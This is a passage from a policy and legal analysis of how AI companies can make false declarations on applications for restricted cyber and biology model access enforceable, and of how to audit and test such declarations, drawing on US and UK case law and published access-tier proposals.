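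The same decision also contains the best reply. The government had compared Louisiana to a company that chooses who may open its franchises. The Court answered that such a company typically owns a brand or product it can sell on the open market, whereas Louisiana was using its power to govern. An AI company owns its model and sells access to it, so it resembles the franchise company much more than it resembles Louisiana.

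The Supreme Court rejected another argument in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), holding that a right to information needed for an economic decision is not property. Prosecutors had argued that a Buffalo builder deprived the victim of such information when he won a large state-funded contract through rigged bidding. A prosecutor therefore cannot rely only on the claim that a false answer deprived Anthropic of an informed choice about a customer. The charge has to identify property that the applicant set out to obtain.

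The most useful case for an AI company is *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). A painting contractor won work from Pennsylvania's transport department by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed the paperwork along. The painting was satisfactory, but the Supreme Court upheld the convictions, holding that someone who uses a material lie to induce a deal can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause a financial loss. An applicant who lied to get a hacking model but paid full price can therefore no longer defend a fraud charge by saying that the company lost nothing.

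The charge might still fail. The contractor in *Kousisis* was after money, whereas an applicant for AI access pays for a service, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a service is property. It came fairly close in *Kelly v. United States* (2020), where it accepted that a scheme to obtain public employees' paid labour could be property fraud. Access that a company sells by the amount of text processed, using expensive computers, seems likely to qualify. The argument would be weaker for free access, such as a grant to academic researchers, and weakest where the applicant already paid for the same model and lied only to have its filters removed.

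### Computer-misuse law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed authorised access, to obtain information, among other things. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer in Georgia had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, and held that he had not exceeded his authorised access because he was entitled to use the database, however bad his reason.

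It is fairly clear that a penetration tester who truthfully obtained approval to use an AI model and later used it to attack somebody has not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using the model for a forbidden purpose, though attacking the victim's computers is a separate crime. The law is much less clear when the company granted access only because the applicant lied. A prosecutor would argue that consent obtained by fraud is not consent, and the defence would argue that the company itself granted access. *Van Buren* did not settle this. The Court also left open whether a contract can close off access or only a technical barrier can.

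One provision covers people who gain unauthorised access to a computer with intent to defraud and obtain something of value. It excludes cases where they obtained only the use of the computer, worth no more than $5,000 in a year. This implies that computer use worth more than that can itself count as the thing of value. Someone who used a false identity to get more than $5,000 worth of use from a restricted model in a year could fall within the provision, provided that the access was unauthorised.

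A company can strengthen its legal position by clearly telling people when it has banned them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a firm violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A banned applicant who returns under a new name is therefore easier to take legal action against than one who lied the first time. The decision predates *Van Buren*, but its reasoning fits that case's comparison of access to a gate that is either up or down, since the letter is evidence that the gate was down.

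Prosecutors may decline to bring a charge even where the law allows one. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, violating a website's terms of service is not enough on its own for a federal charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy's examples include embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites. Lying on an application for access to a hacking model is more serious than either, but a prosecutor would probably still want evidence of more than the false form.

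### Export controls

Export rules are unusual because they cover some lies told to private companies. The US Commerce Department's regulations prohibit false or misleading statements to the government in connection with an export, including statements made indirectly through another person. A buyer who tells an American manufacturer that a machine will stay in Singapore, knowing it will go on to China, can violate the rule without writing to an official.

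This may not help much with AI access. The department has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on the provider's servers is not, by itself, an export of that software. Export controls might cover technical information that a model sends abroad, depending on its content, and Congress or the department could also change the rules. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove willfulness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that this may require showing that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, not just that they knew the facts.

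In the clearest recent case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert high-performance AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That case is about hardware, and an AI company can't assume that the same law covers a customer in China who rents a model through somebody else's account.

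### The UK Fraud Act

The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, is in some ways much better suited to false declarations. A person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or expose somebody else to a loss. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anybody believed the lie or acted on it, so an applicant whom the company rejected at the first check could still be guilty.

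Three other features of the Act make false declarations easier to prosecute. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading, so an answer that is literally true can still be false under the Act. It is enough that the person knew it might be untrue. The Act also covers statements submitted to a machine, even if no human reads them, so a declaration that software approves automatically would count.

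However, the gain or loss must be in money or other property, which raises the same question as in the US. An applicant who wanted to sell exploits or stolen data intended to gain money, but the prosecution would have to connect that money to the lie. In *R v Gilbert* (2012), which involved lies told to open a bank account, the Court of Appeal required a link between the false statement and the intended gain. A defendant would argue that lying on the access form gained only access, and that any money would come from later crimes. The Act's separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly applies only to people who avoid paying in full, so an applicant who paid the ordinary price would not commit it.

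### How declarations prove what the signer knew

Most of these crimes require proof of the defendant's state of mind. According to Just Security, prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence and can also rely on willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding learning facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. A well-designed question helps with both because it shows the signer the relevant fact before they act.

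US immigration forms ask applicants whether they have ever taken part in persecuting people. Few persecutors would say yes, but a false "no" gives the government grounds for legal action that it might not otherwise have. Feodor Fedorenko, who had been an armed guard at Treblinka, a Nazi death camp in occupied Poland, concealed this when he applied for a US visa in 1949. He became a citizen in 1970. American courts could not try him for what happened at Treblinka, but in *Fedorenko v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court held that he had to lose his citizenship because the truth would have made him ineligible for the visa. The government did not need to prove that he had personally killed anyone.

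An AI company could do the equivalent by asking applicants about disqualifying facts, such as whether another provider has closed their account for misuse. Almost no one will admit to this on the form. If the company later learns the answer was false, it can act on the lie without having to prove what the applicant did with the other provider's model.

In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court threw out a conviction for obtaining citizenship illegally because the jury had not been told to ask whether the defendant's lie mattered. Divna Maslenjak, a refugee from Bosnia, had told US officials that her husband avoided service in the Bosnian Serb army, when he had been an officer in a brigade implicated in the Srebrenica massacre. When she later applied for citizenship, she denied ever having lied to officials. The government had to show that the truth would have disqualified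 her, or would have led officials to investigate and probably find something that did. A company that collects thirty answers without deciding which would lead to rejection may also struggle to prove that a lie mattered.

Since the 2020 tax year, the first page of the main US tax return has asked whether the taxpayer received or disposed of digital assets, such as bitcoin. Taxpayers already had to report their gains, but the question makes it much harder for someone to claim later that they had never thought about reporting them, especially as they sign the return under penalty of perjury.

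The tax authorities had good reason to expect this to work, because an older question about foreign bank accounts had already helped them. Bryan Williams, who hid more than $7 million in Swiss accounts, answered "no" to that question and later said he had not paid attention to it. In *United States v. Williams* (2012), a federal appeals court found that his failure to report the accounts was willful, partly because he had signed the return and was responsible for knowing what was in it. This was a civil penalty case, where recklessness was enough to show willfulness. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would need stronger evidence that an applicant had read the question.

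### How a false answer escapes

Prosecutors most often lose these cases because the wording is vague. In *United States v. Harra* (2021), a federal appeals court overturned the false-statement convictions of four bank executives who had left some loans out of their reports of "past due" loans. The phrase had more than one reasonable meaning, and prosecutors had not proved that the reports were false under each one.

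This is a serious problem for some of the wording AI companies use. In its biology terms, OpenAI asks customers to warrant that they have insider-risk controls, such as "background checks where appropriate". A laboratory that has never checked anybody could say that it did not consider checks appropriate, or that it had chosen other controls, since background checks are only an example. The clause may remind honest customers what to think about, but it would be very hard to prove that anyone's warranty was false.

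People can also mislead without saying anything untrue. While the film producer Samuel Bronston was testifying about his company's bankruptcy, a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account for almost five years. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the speaker meant to mislead, and that the questioner should have asked a follow-up question. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), it applied a similar rule to the statute on lying to banks, which covers false statements but not misleading ones that are true.

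Bronston's trick of giving a true but misleading answer is easy on an access form, because nobody asks a follow-up question. Asked whether its testers hold professional certificates, a firm might write "Our lead tester has been certified since 2019" when the other eleven have no certificate. A yes-or-no box with space for details underneath prevents this. A misleading half-truth can still amount to fraud in both the US and the UK.

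To support a conviction, a false answer must also have been capable of influencing a government decision. Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, did not disclose his ties to a Chinese university on a form his university required. Federal agencies funded his research, and a jury convicted him under section 1001. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction by two votes to one. It found no evidence that the form could have influenced any funding decision then before the agencies.

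Tao's case suggests that if an AI company asks customers to confirm their answers every year but bases no decision on the form, a false answer may be immaterial. The company can solve this by making access expire on a fixed date and renewing it only after a reviewer has read the new answers.

The declaration's wording won't help if the company can't show who signed it. US law accepts electronic signatures, but someone still has to prove that a particular person made one. The growing use of AI agents makes this harder. A customer whose agent filled in the form is probably still bound by the contract, since companies are generally responsible for the tools they use to make agreements. But a criminal case requires a person who knew the answer was false, and a defendant who says that an AI assistant completed the form and they clicked submit could raise a reasonable doubt. The video call suggested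 earlier for the most sensitive tiers would help here too, if the company recorded it.

Finally, the signer may be in a country that won't send its citizens to the US for trial, such as Russia, China or Iran. The company can still sue, and customers can agree in the contract that a particular court may hear disputes. This avoids an argument over whether an American court has power over a foreign defendant, but it helps only if the defendant has money or equipment that the court can reach.

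### Lawsuits and charges so far

The best-documented lawsuit about unlawful access to generative AI did not involve a declaration. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. Microsoft calls their network Storm-2139 and says it collected customers' publicly exposed login credentials, used them to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service, and resold the access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The network's customers used the access largely to make sexual images of celebrities.

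Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) lists the legal claims, which include computer misuse, bypassing technical protections on copyrighted software, racketeering and interference with customers' contracts. None depends on a false statement in an application. The defendants had never applied for anything, so Microsoft had no promise to enforce. Microsoft also had to explain at length why a court in Virginia could hear the case, noting, for example, that a Virginia organisation managed the ".org" addresses the group used.

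The racketeering claim includes an allegation of wire fraud. Microsoft identified the property taken as tokens, the units in which it sells the service, that its customers had already paid for. Fraud is much easier to argue on those facts than when an applicant lies and then pays for access. For the copyright claims, Microsoft asked for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, as an alternative to proving its actual losses. For 2,500 acts, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. A company can seek these damages from people who break through its technical barriers, but probably not from someone it let in.

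The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft says that members then began blaming one another, and several suspected members wrote to its lawyers to accuse others. The company calls this a powerful deterrent. The accusations are good evidence that the members were frightened, probably more by the prospect of being identified than by any particular legal claim. But other members responded by posting the lawyers' names and photographs online, and Microsoft has not published figures showing that the theft of access fell.

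Other cases show what a court order can do against people abroad. In 2021, Microsoft won a default judgment and permanent injunction against defendants it never identified, in a case that wasn't about AI (Justia, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*). According to Cahill (2024), a law firm that represents Microsoft, the company also sued three people in Vietnam who had used bots that could get past its CAPTCHA tests to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts. They violated the court's first order, and Microsoft had to seek another. Injunctions are still useful because US internet companies will obey them and take down addresses and servers, whether or not the defendants comply.

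In 2026 the largest known deceptions of AI companies led to accusations but, as far as is publicly known, no lawsuits. Anthropic described the distillation campaigns it exposed in February as a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it took its later complaint about Alibaba to lawmakers. Suing in the US would have meant disclosing details of its detection methods, and Chinese courts might well have refused to enforce a judgment. Feldman and two co-authors argue that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers of American models. The Beijing resellers they describe advertise openly and take payment through WeChat and Alipay, which suggests that they aren't very worried about legal action.

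No public charge or lawsuit appears to depend on a false answer in a trusted-access application. Prosecutors have brought other kinds of AI cases that don't concern lies told to get into a restricted model. In November 2026, for example, they charged three people over an alleged $129 million fraud against companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors seldom pursue lies on the federal gun form, where a statute clearly applies, so they are unlikely to take the first case over a false application unless the applicant also did some damage.

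### Rewriting "I will use this responsibly"

A promise to use a model responsibly is almost impossible to prove false, because "responsibly" has no agreed meaning and the promise is about the future. American law treats a promise as fraudulent if the person never meant to keep it, but proving this requires evidence of what the applicant intended when signing.

For a penetration tester, the most important part of acting responsibly is having the owner's permission. The promise discussed earlier, to test only systems whose owners have authorised it, would at least give the company a clear contract term to enforce. Turning it into a question about the present gives "Are you authorised to test your target systems?", which someone can answer falsely today. But an applicant could claim to have relied on a conversation with a junior employee, or to have meant some other system. The next version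 deals with both:

An application form can ask applicants to name the first system they will test with the access, and the organisation that controls it. It can then ask whether they already have a written message from that organisation giving them permission to test that system. An email counts, but a conversation does not. Applicants who answer yes give the sender and date of the message. Those who answer no cannot have access yet, but can apply again when they have permission.

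Suppose an applicant names a hospital's booking system, ticks "yes" and gives the name of the hospital's head of security. The hospital has never heard of the applicant. A company or prosecutor would then be in this position:

| What someone has to prove | "I will use this responsibly" | Questions 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false | Competing opinions about what is responsible | The hospital says it sent no such message |
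| The signer knew | Little, unless private messages reveal a plan | The signer made up a message, a sender and a date |
| The statement was material | Nobody can say what a different answer would have changed | The form says that "no" means no access, and the reviewer's log shows approval after "yes" |
| The company relied on it | Doubtful, since everybody signs | The reviewer recorded the answer as a reason for approval |

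The same answers would have let the reviewer telephone the hospital before approving the application, which would have been better than any of this.

Some dishonest applicants would get past both questions. A tester with a real contract could answer truthfully about one client and then attack somebody else. The company could reduce this risk by asking both questions again for each new system and opening the tools for that system only after receiving the answers. Each answer would then come before a decision, which avoids the problem in Tao's case. A tester who never declares the extra target would be breaking the contract, and the company might detect this in its usage logs, but the tester would not have given a false answer.

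The questions also create problems for honest firms. Many have promised their clients not to reveal who they are testing, and a list of organisations with known weaknesses would be valuable to a thief. The company could let these firms withhold the client's name, record only the date of the permission and a reference number, and promise to show the message if asked. The company could not then telephone the client in advance, but a firm that later failed to produce the message would have broken a clear promise.

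## Choosing the checks and testing whether the declaration works

Before approving a penetration tester, a reviewer can call the hospital to find out whether it gave permission, regardless of what the tester signed. The call takes a few minutes. Most other checks take longer or require more from honest applicants, and each works much better on some kinds of applicant than on others.

### Which check affects whom

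The ratings below are a rough judgement about the four dishonest groups described earlier. I based them on how those groups have behaved, because nobody seems to have published measurements.

| Addition to the signature | Firms that exaggerate | Criminals | State-backed groups | People using someone else's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Little effect, since they give true names | Stops some invented identities | Confirms a name, not a purpose | Little effect once the owner has passed |
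| Employer's confirmation | Weak, because the employer gains too | Stops some invented jobs | Weak if the employer runs the project | None |
| Named officer who signs | Probably strong | Some effect on insiders at real firms | Weak | None |
| Data retention and monitoring | Rarely reveals a missing control | Can reveal an attack | Can reveal one, but research may look ordinary | Best chance of detection |
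| Random audits | Strong | Find very few | Find very few | May alert the real owner |
| Re-attestation | Modest | Little effect | Little effect | None |
| Withdrawal | Strong, since they lose a tool they need | Ends one account's access | Ends one account's access | Ends it, at the owner's expense |

An identity check reveals little about an applicant's intentions. But according to *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for reusable identity checks, several passports and verified addresses make an identity harder to fabricate in full and give investigators an accountable person to find later.

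Checking identity once doesn't protect the account afterwards. Biometric Update distinguishes the check that ties a real person to an account from the hardware key that guards each later login. Thieves want accounts whose owners have already passed the identity check, and only the key does much to stop them. But when an individual turns on the security that Daybreak requires, OpenAI disables password sign-in and the usual email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account.

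An employer's confirmation is worth most when the employer has something to lose and little to gain from a lie. That is true of a university vouching for a visiting researcher, but not of a testing firm vouching for its own staff, because the firm wants the access too. Asking a named officer at the firm may work better, if the AI company asks about a specific fact and picks the right officer. The head of personnel can look up whether the firm's freelancers passed their background checks, whereas a chief executive will probably sign whatever the sales team provides.

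Monitoring looks at what people do, so it is the main defence against anyone whose paperwork is in order, but it needs records. Anthropic requires everyone in its cyber programme to accept data retention, except organisations that already have an exemption. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud service keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain models, including Claude Mythos, in dual-use settings. If a client complains in November about a test in March, those logs will be gone. A company should therefore keep the signed answers and the reviewer's notes much longer than the prompts.

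A declaration can improve monitoring even if it deters nobody. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, give the example of two researchers whose designs both resemble viral proteins. One declared an influenza vaccine project, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The other declared a project on mitochondrial genomes, the genes in a cell's energy-producing parts, and the mismatch would lead to a closer look. A declaration such as "I will do beneficial research" would have fitted both projects, so the reviewer could not have used it to tell them apart.

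Random audits work well on firms that exaggerate, because an auditor can check whether the screening records exist. They work much less well on criminals and state-backed groups, who may act through a corrupt employee at a real security company that has every document the auditor wants.

Re-attestation, or asking customers to confirm their answers again, mostly catches facts that have changed. Anthropic lets an approved customer add people without reapplying, up to the limit for its tier, provided that each meets the security requirements. A firm could truthfully declare that everyone with access has passed a background check, then make the statement false the next day by adding a colleague who hasn't. The best time to ask again is when the administrator adds someone, and the question should cover only that person.

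Losing access hurts a firm that uses the model every day, but a firm banned by one company may still be able to use another's model. Feldman and colleagues propose that providers of biological tools share lists of the users and institutions they have excluded. This would make a ban a much stronger penalty, but it would also spread mistakes. If OpenAI had listed the accounts it removed because of its own technical fault, honest researchers would have lost access to every participating provider at once. A shared list would need a human decision behind each entry, a stated reason and a quick appeal. Feldman and colleagues do ask for human review before a provider suspends anyone.

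### What the checks cost honest people

Delay is the most obvious drawback, and a company can easily reduce it. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant access to any lower tier they qualify for. Review time also costs the company money. An extra half-hour on each of 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working full time for a year.

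People without an institution have a harder time qualifying. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for its higher tiers. A small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with offensive security certificates. An honest, talented tester who set up a business alone last spring can't meet those requirements.

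Feldman and colleagues defend a rule of this kind for biology. They argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools that can design pandemic agents on their own, and that most biological designs need a laboratory before they have any practical effect. An institution could sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for them. The argument is fairly persuasive for biology but much weaker for cybersecurity, where an independent researcher with a laptop can find a serious flaw and report it. Sponsorship might still help there, for example if an established open-source project vouched for one of its volunteers.

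Applicants can also fail for reasons unrelated to honesty. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These may be sensible grounds for refusal, but they make a company's refusal figures a poor measure of how many applicants lied.

Some users also worry about privacy. According to Anthropic, Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. TechRadar reported that some users still feared the data would be used for other purposes. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that the checks will deter hackers, but that some users will switch to providers that don't check identity or will run their own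 models. It gives no figures for either effect.

Retained prompts raise a different privacy problem, because a penetration tester's logs may describe security holes that a client hasn't fixed yet. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That should reassure clients, provided Anthropic can still investigate an alarm.

### Proposals for tiered access, and their critics

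Most published proposals match the checks to the danger. The most detailed one for biology is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets different rules for downloading a whole model and for using it through the developer's servers.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
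|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason for access |

The rule for hosted use is less strict because the developer can monitor that use and keep the safeguards in place. For an "identifiable, legitimate" user, the developer might check an email address and an affiliation. For someone who needs a reason for access, it might add a video call or government ID and look for publications. For a specific project, it could read the grant documents and contact a second person at the institution who knows the plans. For risky orders, makers of synthetic DNA sometimes also ask for signed approval from an institutional biosafety officer.

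Carter and Butchello also suggest that developers of tools at levels 3 and 4 could require a signature instead of a click when users accept limits on sharing. The experiments on typed oaths support this only weakly, and none of those oaths were about sharing a tool.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort the questions people ask instead of the tools. They wrote 542 test prompts in three sets. They propose that models answer the benign set for everyone and refuse the most dangerous set for nearly everyone, except biosecurity specialists who need to test the safeguards and have passed extra vetting. The middle set, which covers topics such as general methods of engineering viruses, would be open to verified researchers. Fewer scientists would then have to apply, so reviewers could spend longer on those who did.

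Controlling data is another option. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares Carter and Butchello's framework with a proposal in the journal *Science* for governing the biological data used to build such tools. Carter and Butchello also mention controlling data, since a developer who trained a model on private data can limit copies of the model by guarding that data.

All these schemes cover only tools that somebody still controls. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone can download them without signing anything. Chan and colleagues also warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model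 less effective against them.

Other critics worry about who decides on access. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues that no single company can see all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on, so ad hoc access will leave whole sectors exposed. Organisations turned away without an explanation can't tell whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the companies also make money from selective access. OpenAI says a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval. Outsiders can't check whether a large customer gets an easier review, so published figures would be more helpful than assurances.

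Even a good scheme can ask some applicants the wrong questions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and security researchers. An evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is may have no client or target system, so a declaration about authorised testing would make no sense for them. Evaluators need their own form, or they will have to give misleading answers on one written for other applicants.

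### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply. Of these, 9,500 tell the truth, 480 overstate their controls, and 20 have harmful aims and lie about something on the form. That makes 500 false forms, or 5%. For simplicity, the company approves everyone. It then introduces a better declaration, which cuts overstatement by a quarter, and starts auditing 5% of grants at random. An audit detects a lie 80% of the time, so each lie has a 4% chance of discovery (0.05 × 0.8).

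| | Overstate their controls | Harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new declaration | 480 | 20 |
| After it | 360 | about 20 |
| Found by the audits, on average | 14.4 | 0.8 |

The declaration eliminates 120 false forms, which should leave thieves fewer badly protected accounts. It may have little effect on the 20 applicants who hide their purpose. On average the audits find 0.8 of them, and there is a 44% chance of finding none (0.96^20). Even 0.8 is generous, because it assumes that auditors detect a hidden purpose as easily as a missing record.

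The 4% matters more for the exaggerators. In the decision model used earlier, signing starts to change the consultant's mind at exactly that chance of being caught. A company could do better with the same staff by checking less about each customer. If a full audit takes four hours, 500 of them take 2,000 hours. If requesting and reading one set of records takes an hour, the same 2,000 hours cover a fifth of all customers. Someone who lied about the fact those records verify would then face a 16% chance of being caught, enough to make the consultant honest without a declaration.

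Almost any check before approval does more to stop the 20 lying applicants than the audits do. An identity check that turned away one in ten of them would stop two. But if it also wrongly rejected 1% of the truthful applicants, 95 honest people would have to appeal.

Monitoring covers every customer, but its alarms are unreliable because harmful users are rare. Suppose 20 of about 10,000 customers are harmful, and monitoring flags 90% of them and, by mistake, 1% of everyone else. It would flag 18 harmful users and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of the flagged users would be harmless. This is a strong reason to have someone investigate an alarm before closing an account.

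### Testing one wording against another

The quarter in this example is a guess. A company can replace it with a measurement by running a randomised trial on its own form, showing half the applicants one declaration and half another. Only the statement beside the question differs between the two groups. The warranty stays in everybody's terms, so the company gives up no legal claim.

The software should assign the wording to each organisation rather than to each visit, to avoid the problem in Guatemala's tax trial. The company should also preregister the trial.

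The company then has to find out who told the truth. After applicants sign but before it decides whether to grant access, it can pick some at random from both groups and ask for records that support one of their answers. The people who judge the records shouldn't know which wording the applicant saw. The company should count applicants who don't reply separately, because they may be lying, busy or unwilling to hand over staff files.

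The test should also count abandoned forms, because leaving them out can make the results misleading. Suppose 5,000 people open each version, and 250 in each group lie. Everybody submits the form with the old wording, so 5% of the submitted forms are false. The new wording scares off 500 honest applicants, so 5.6% of the 4,500 submitted forms are false, and the new wording appears to have encouraged lying. Dividing the lies by the number of people who opened the form gives 5% for both versions. Counting abandoned forms also shows that the new wording lost 500 applicants.

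It is hard to know which of the applicants who gave up were honest. But if a portal verifies applicants before they reach the declaration, as Anthropic's does, the company at least knows who gave up. It could compare the public records of those who stopped under each wording, and might learn that the harsher wording mainly deterred established one-person firms.

The company can measure one outcome with very few audits. If the form includes the answer "I cannot confirm this", the company can count how many people in each group choose it. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so about the same share of each really lacks background checks. If 8% admit this under the old wording and 10% under the new one, the new wording probably led some people to admit it who would otherwise have lied. The unemployment trial by Hauser and colleagues counted admissions in much the same way. A nervous firm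 that does have the records might also choose this answer, so the company should check a small sample of the applicants who choose it.

Covert tests measure how often the checks stop an impostor. An independent team should file the applications, and a few people inside the company should know about them and end each test before anybody uses the model. GAO's tests show the value of covert testing, but a programme needs more than two or three attempts. If 30 test applications go in and the reviewers stop 24, the measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between roughly 60% and 90%. If they stop all 30, up to one impostor in ten might still get through.

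Some covert applicants should be genuine independent researchers who qualify. A programme that rejected everyone would score perfectly on the impostors.

### How many applicants a trial needs

Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if the effect is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

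n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements under the two wordings. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 5% to 4%, the sum is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 in each group.

| Share of false statements, old wording and new | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|
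| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
| 5% and 3.8% (the invented pool) | about 4,600 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 |

The trial needs so many people because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between groups. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. Each extra wording needs another group of the same size, so a company with a few thousand applicants a year should test two very different declarations rather than five drafts that differ by a phrase.

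These figures also assume that the company learns the truth about everyone in the trial. If its audits miss a fifth of the lies, the 4,600 rises to about 5,800. Routine audits would check too few people. With 10,000 applicants and a 5% audit rate, the company would check 250 people in each group and find about ten false statements under the old wording and eight under the new one, a difference too small to show whether the new wording works.

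Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would require checking 13,400 people. At four hours each, that would take one person about 30 years. It would take less work to check a single fact, choose a fact that firms often get wrong, or count admissions. Detecting a rise in admissions from 8% to 10% takes about 3,200 applicants in each group and very little auditing. Two AI companies could also run the same trial and combine their results.

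### Why nobody can measure the effect on the 20

Suppose the company somehow knew which applicants had harmful aims. With the 10,000 split in half, each group would contain about ten of them. A declaration that deterred half would leave ten in one group and five in the other, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. To detect a halving from 1 in 1,000, a trial needs 94,000 applicants in total. (The invented pool has 2 in 1,000, which would still call for about 47,000.)

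In reality the company doesn't know. If it discovers only 4% of these applicants, it would be comparing 4 in 100,000 with 2 in 100,000, and the trial would need nearly 1.2 million people in each group. Better audits can't solve this completely, because an applicant who intends harm may not have submitted any false documents. Someone who plans to sell exploits next year may have a real job, client and certificate today, and if they never act on the plan, an audit would have nothing to find.

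Comparing misuse before and after the new declaration doesn't solve the problem either, because the company will usually have changed its filters, models and identity checks in the same months, and attackers may have moved to a rival. The company also can't assume that criminals responded to the declaration just because the exaggerators did.

The company can measure how well its defences work when deterrence fails. It can estimate the share of test impostors it stops, and the time between the first misuse of an approved account and the withdrawal of access. It can also compare the signed answers for every approved account that was later misused with what happened. Ten such cases in which every answer was true would be a good reason to stop rewriting the declaration and spend the money on monitoring.

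### Figures worth publishing

OpenAI and Anthropic could help each other, and everyone else who runs such a programme, by publishing a few numbers every year:

- applications, approvals, refusals and abandoned forms for each tier
- the share of randomly audited customers who had made a false statement, with the margin of error
- false answers that customers corrected before anyone asked
- withdrawals of access, with separate counts for false answers, misuse, lapsed security and the company's own mistakes
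- the results of covert tests, without the methods
- waiting times and refusal rates for individuals, small firms and applicants from poorer countries
- appeals, and how many succeeded

Carter and Butchello's interviewees repeatedly raised the worry that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. The company could use the refusal rates to test this. A high refusal rate for one group wouldn't prove bias, but it would help the company choose which files a person should reread.

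Publishing a low audit rate may reassure liars, so a company with a low rate could show it to an outside evaluator and publish only the findings, with the number of approvals rounded. A company that checked one fact for a fifth of its customers could print its rate on the declaration form.
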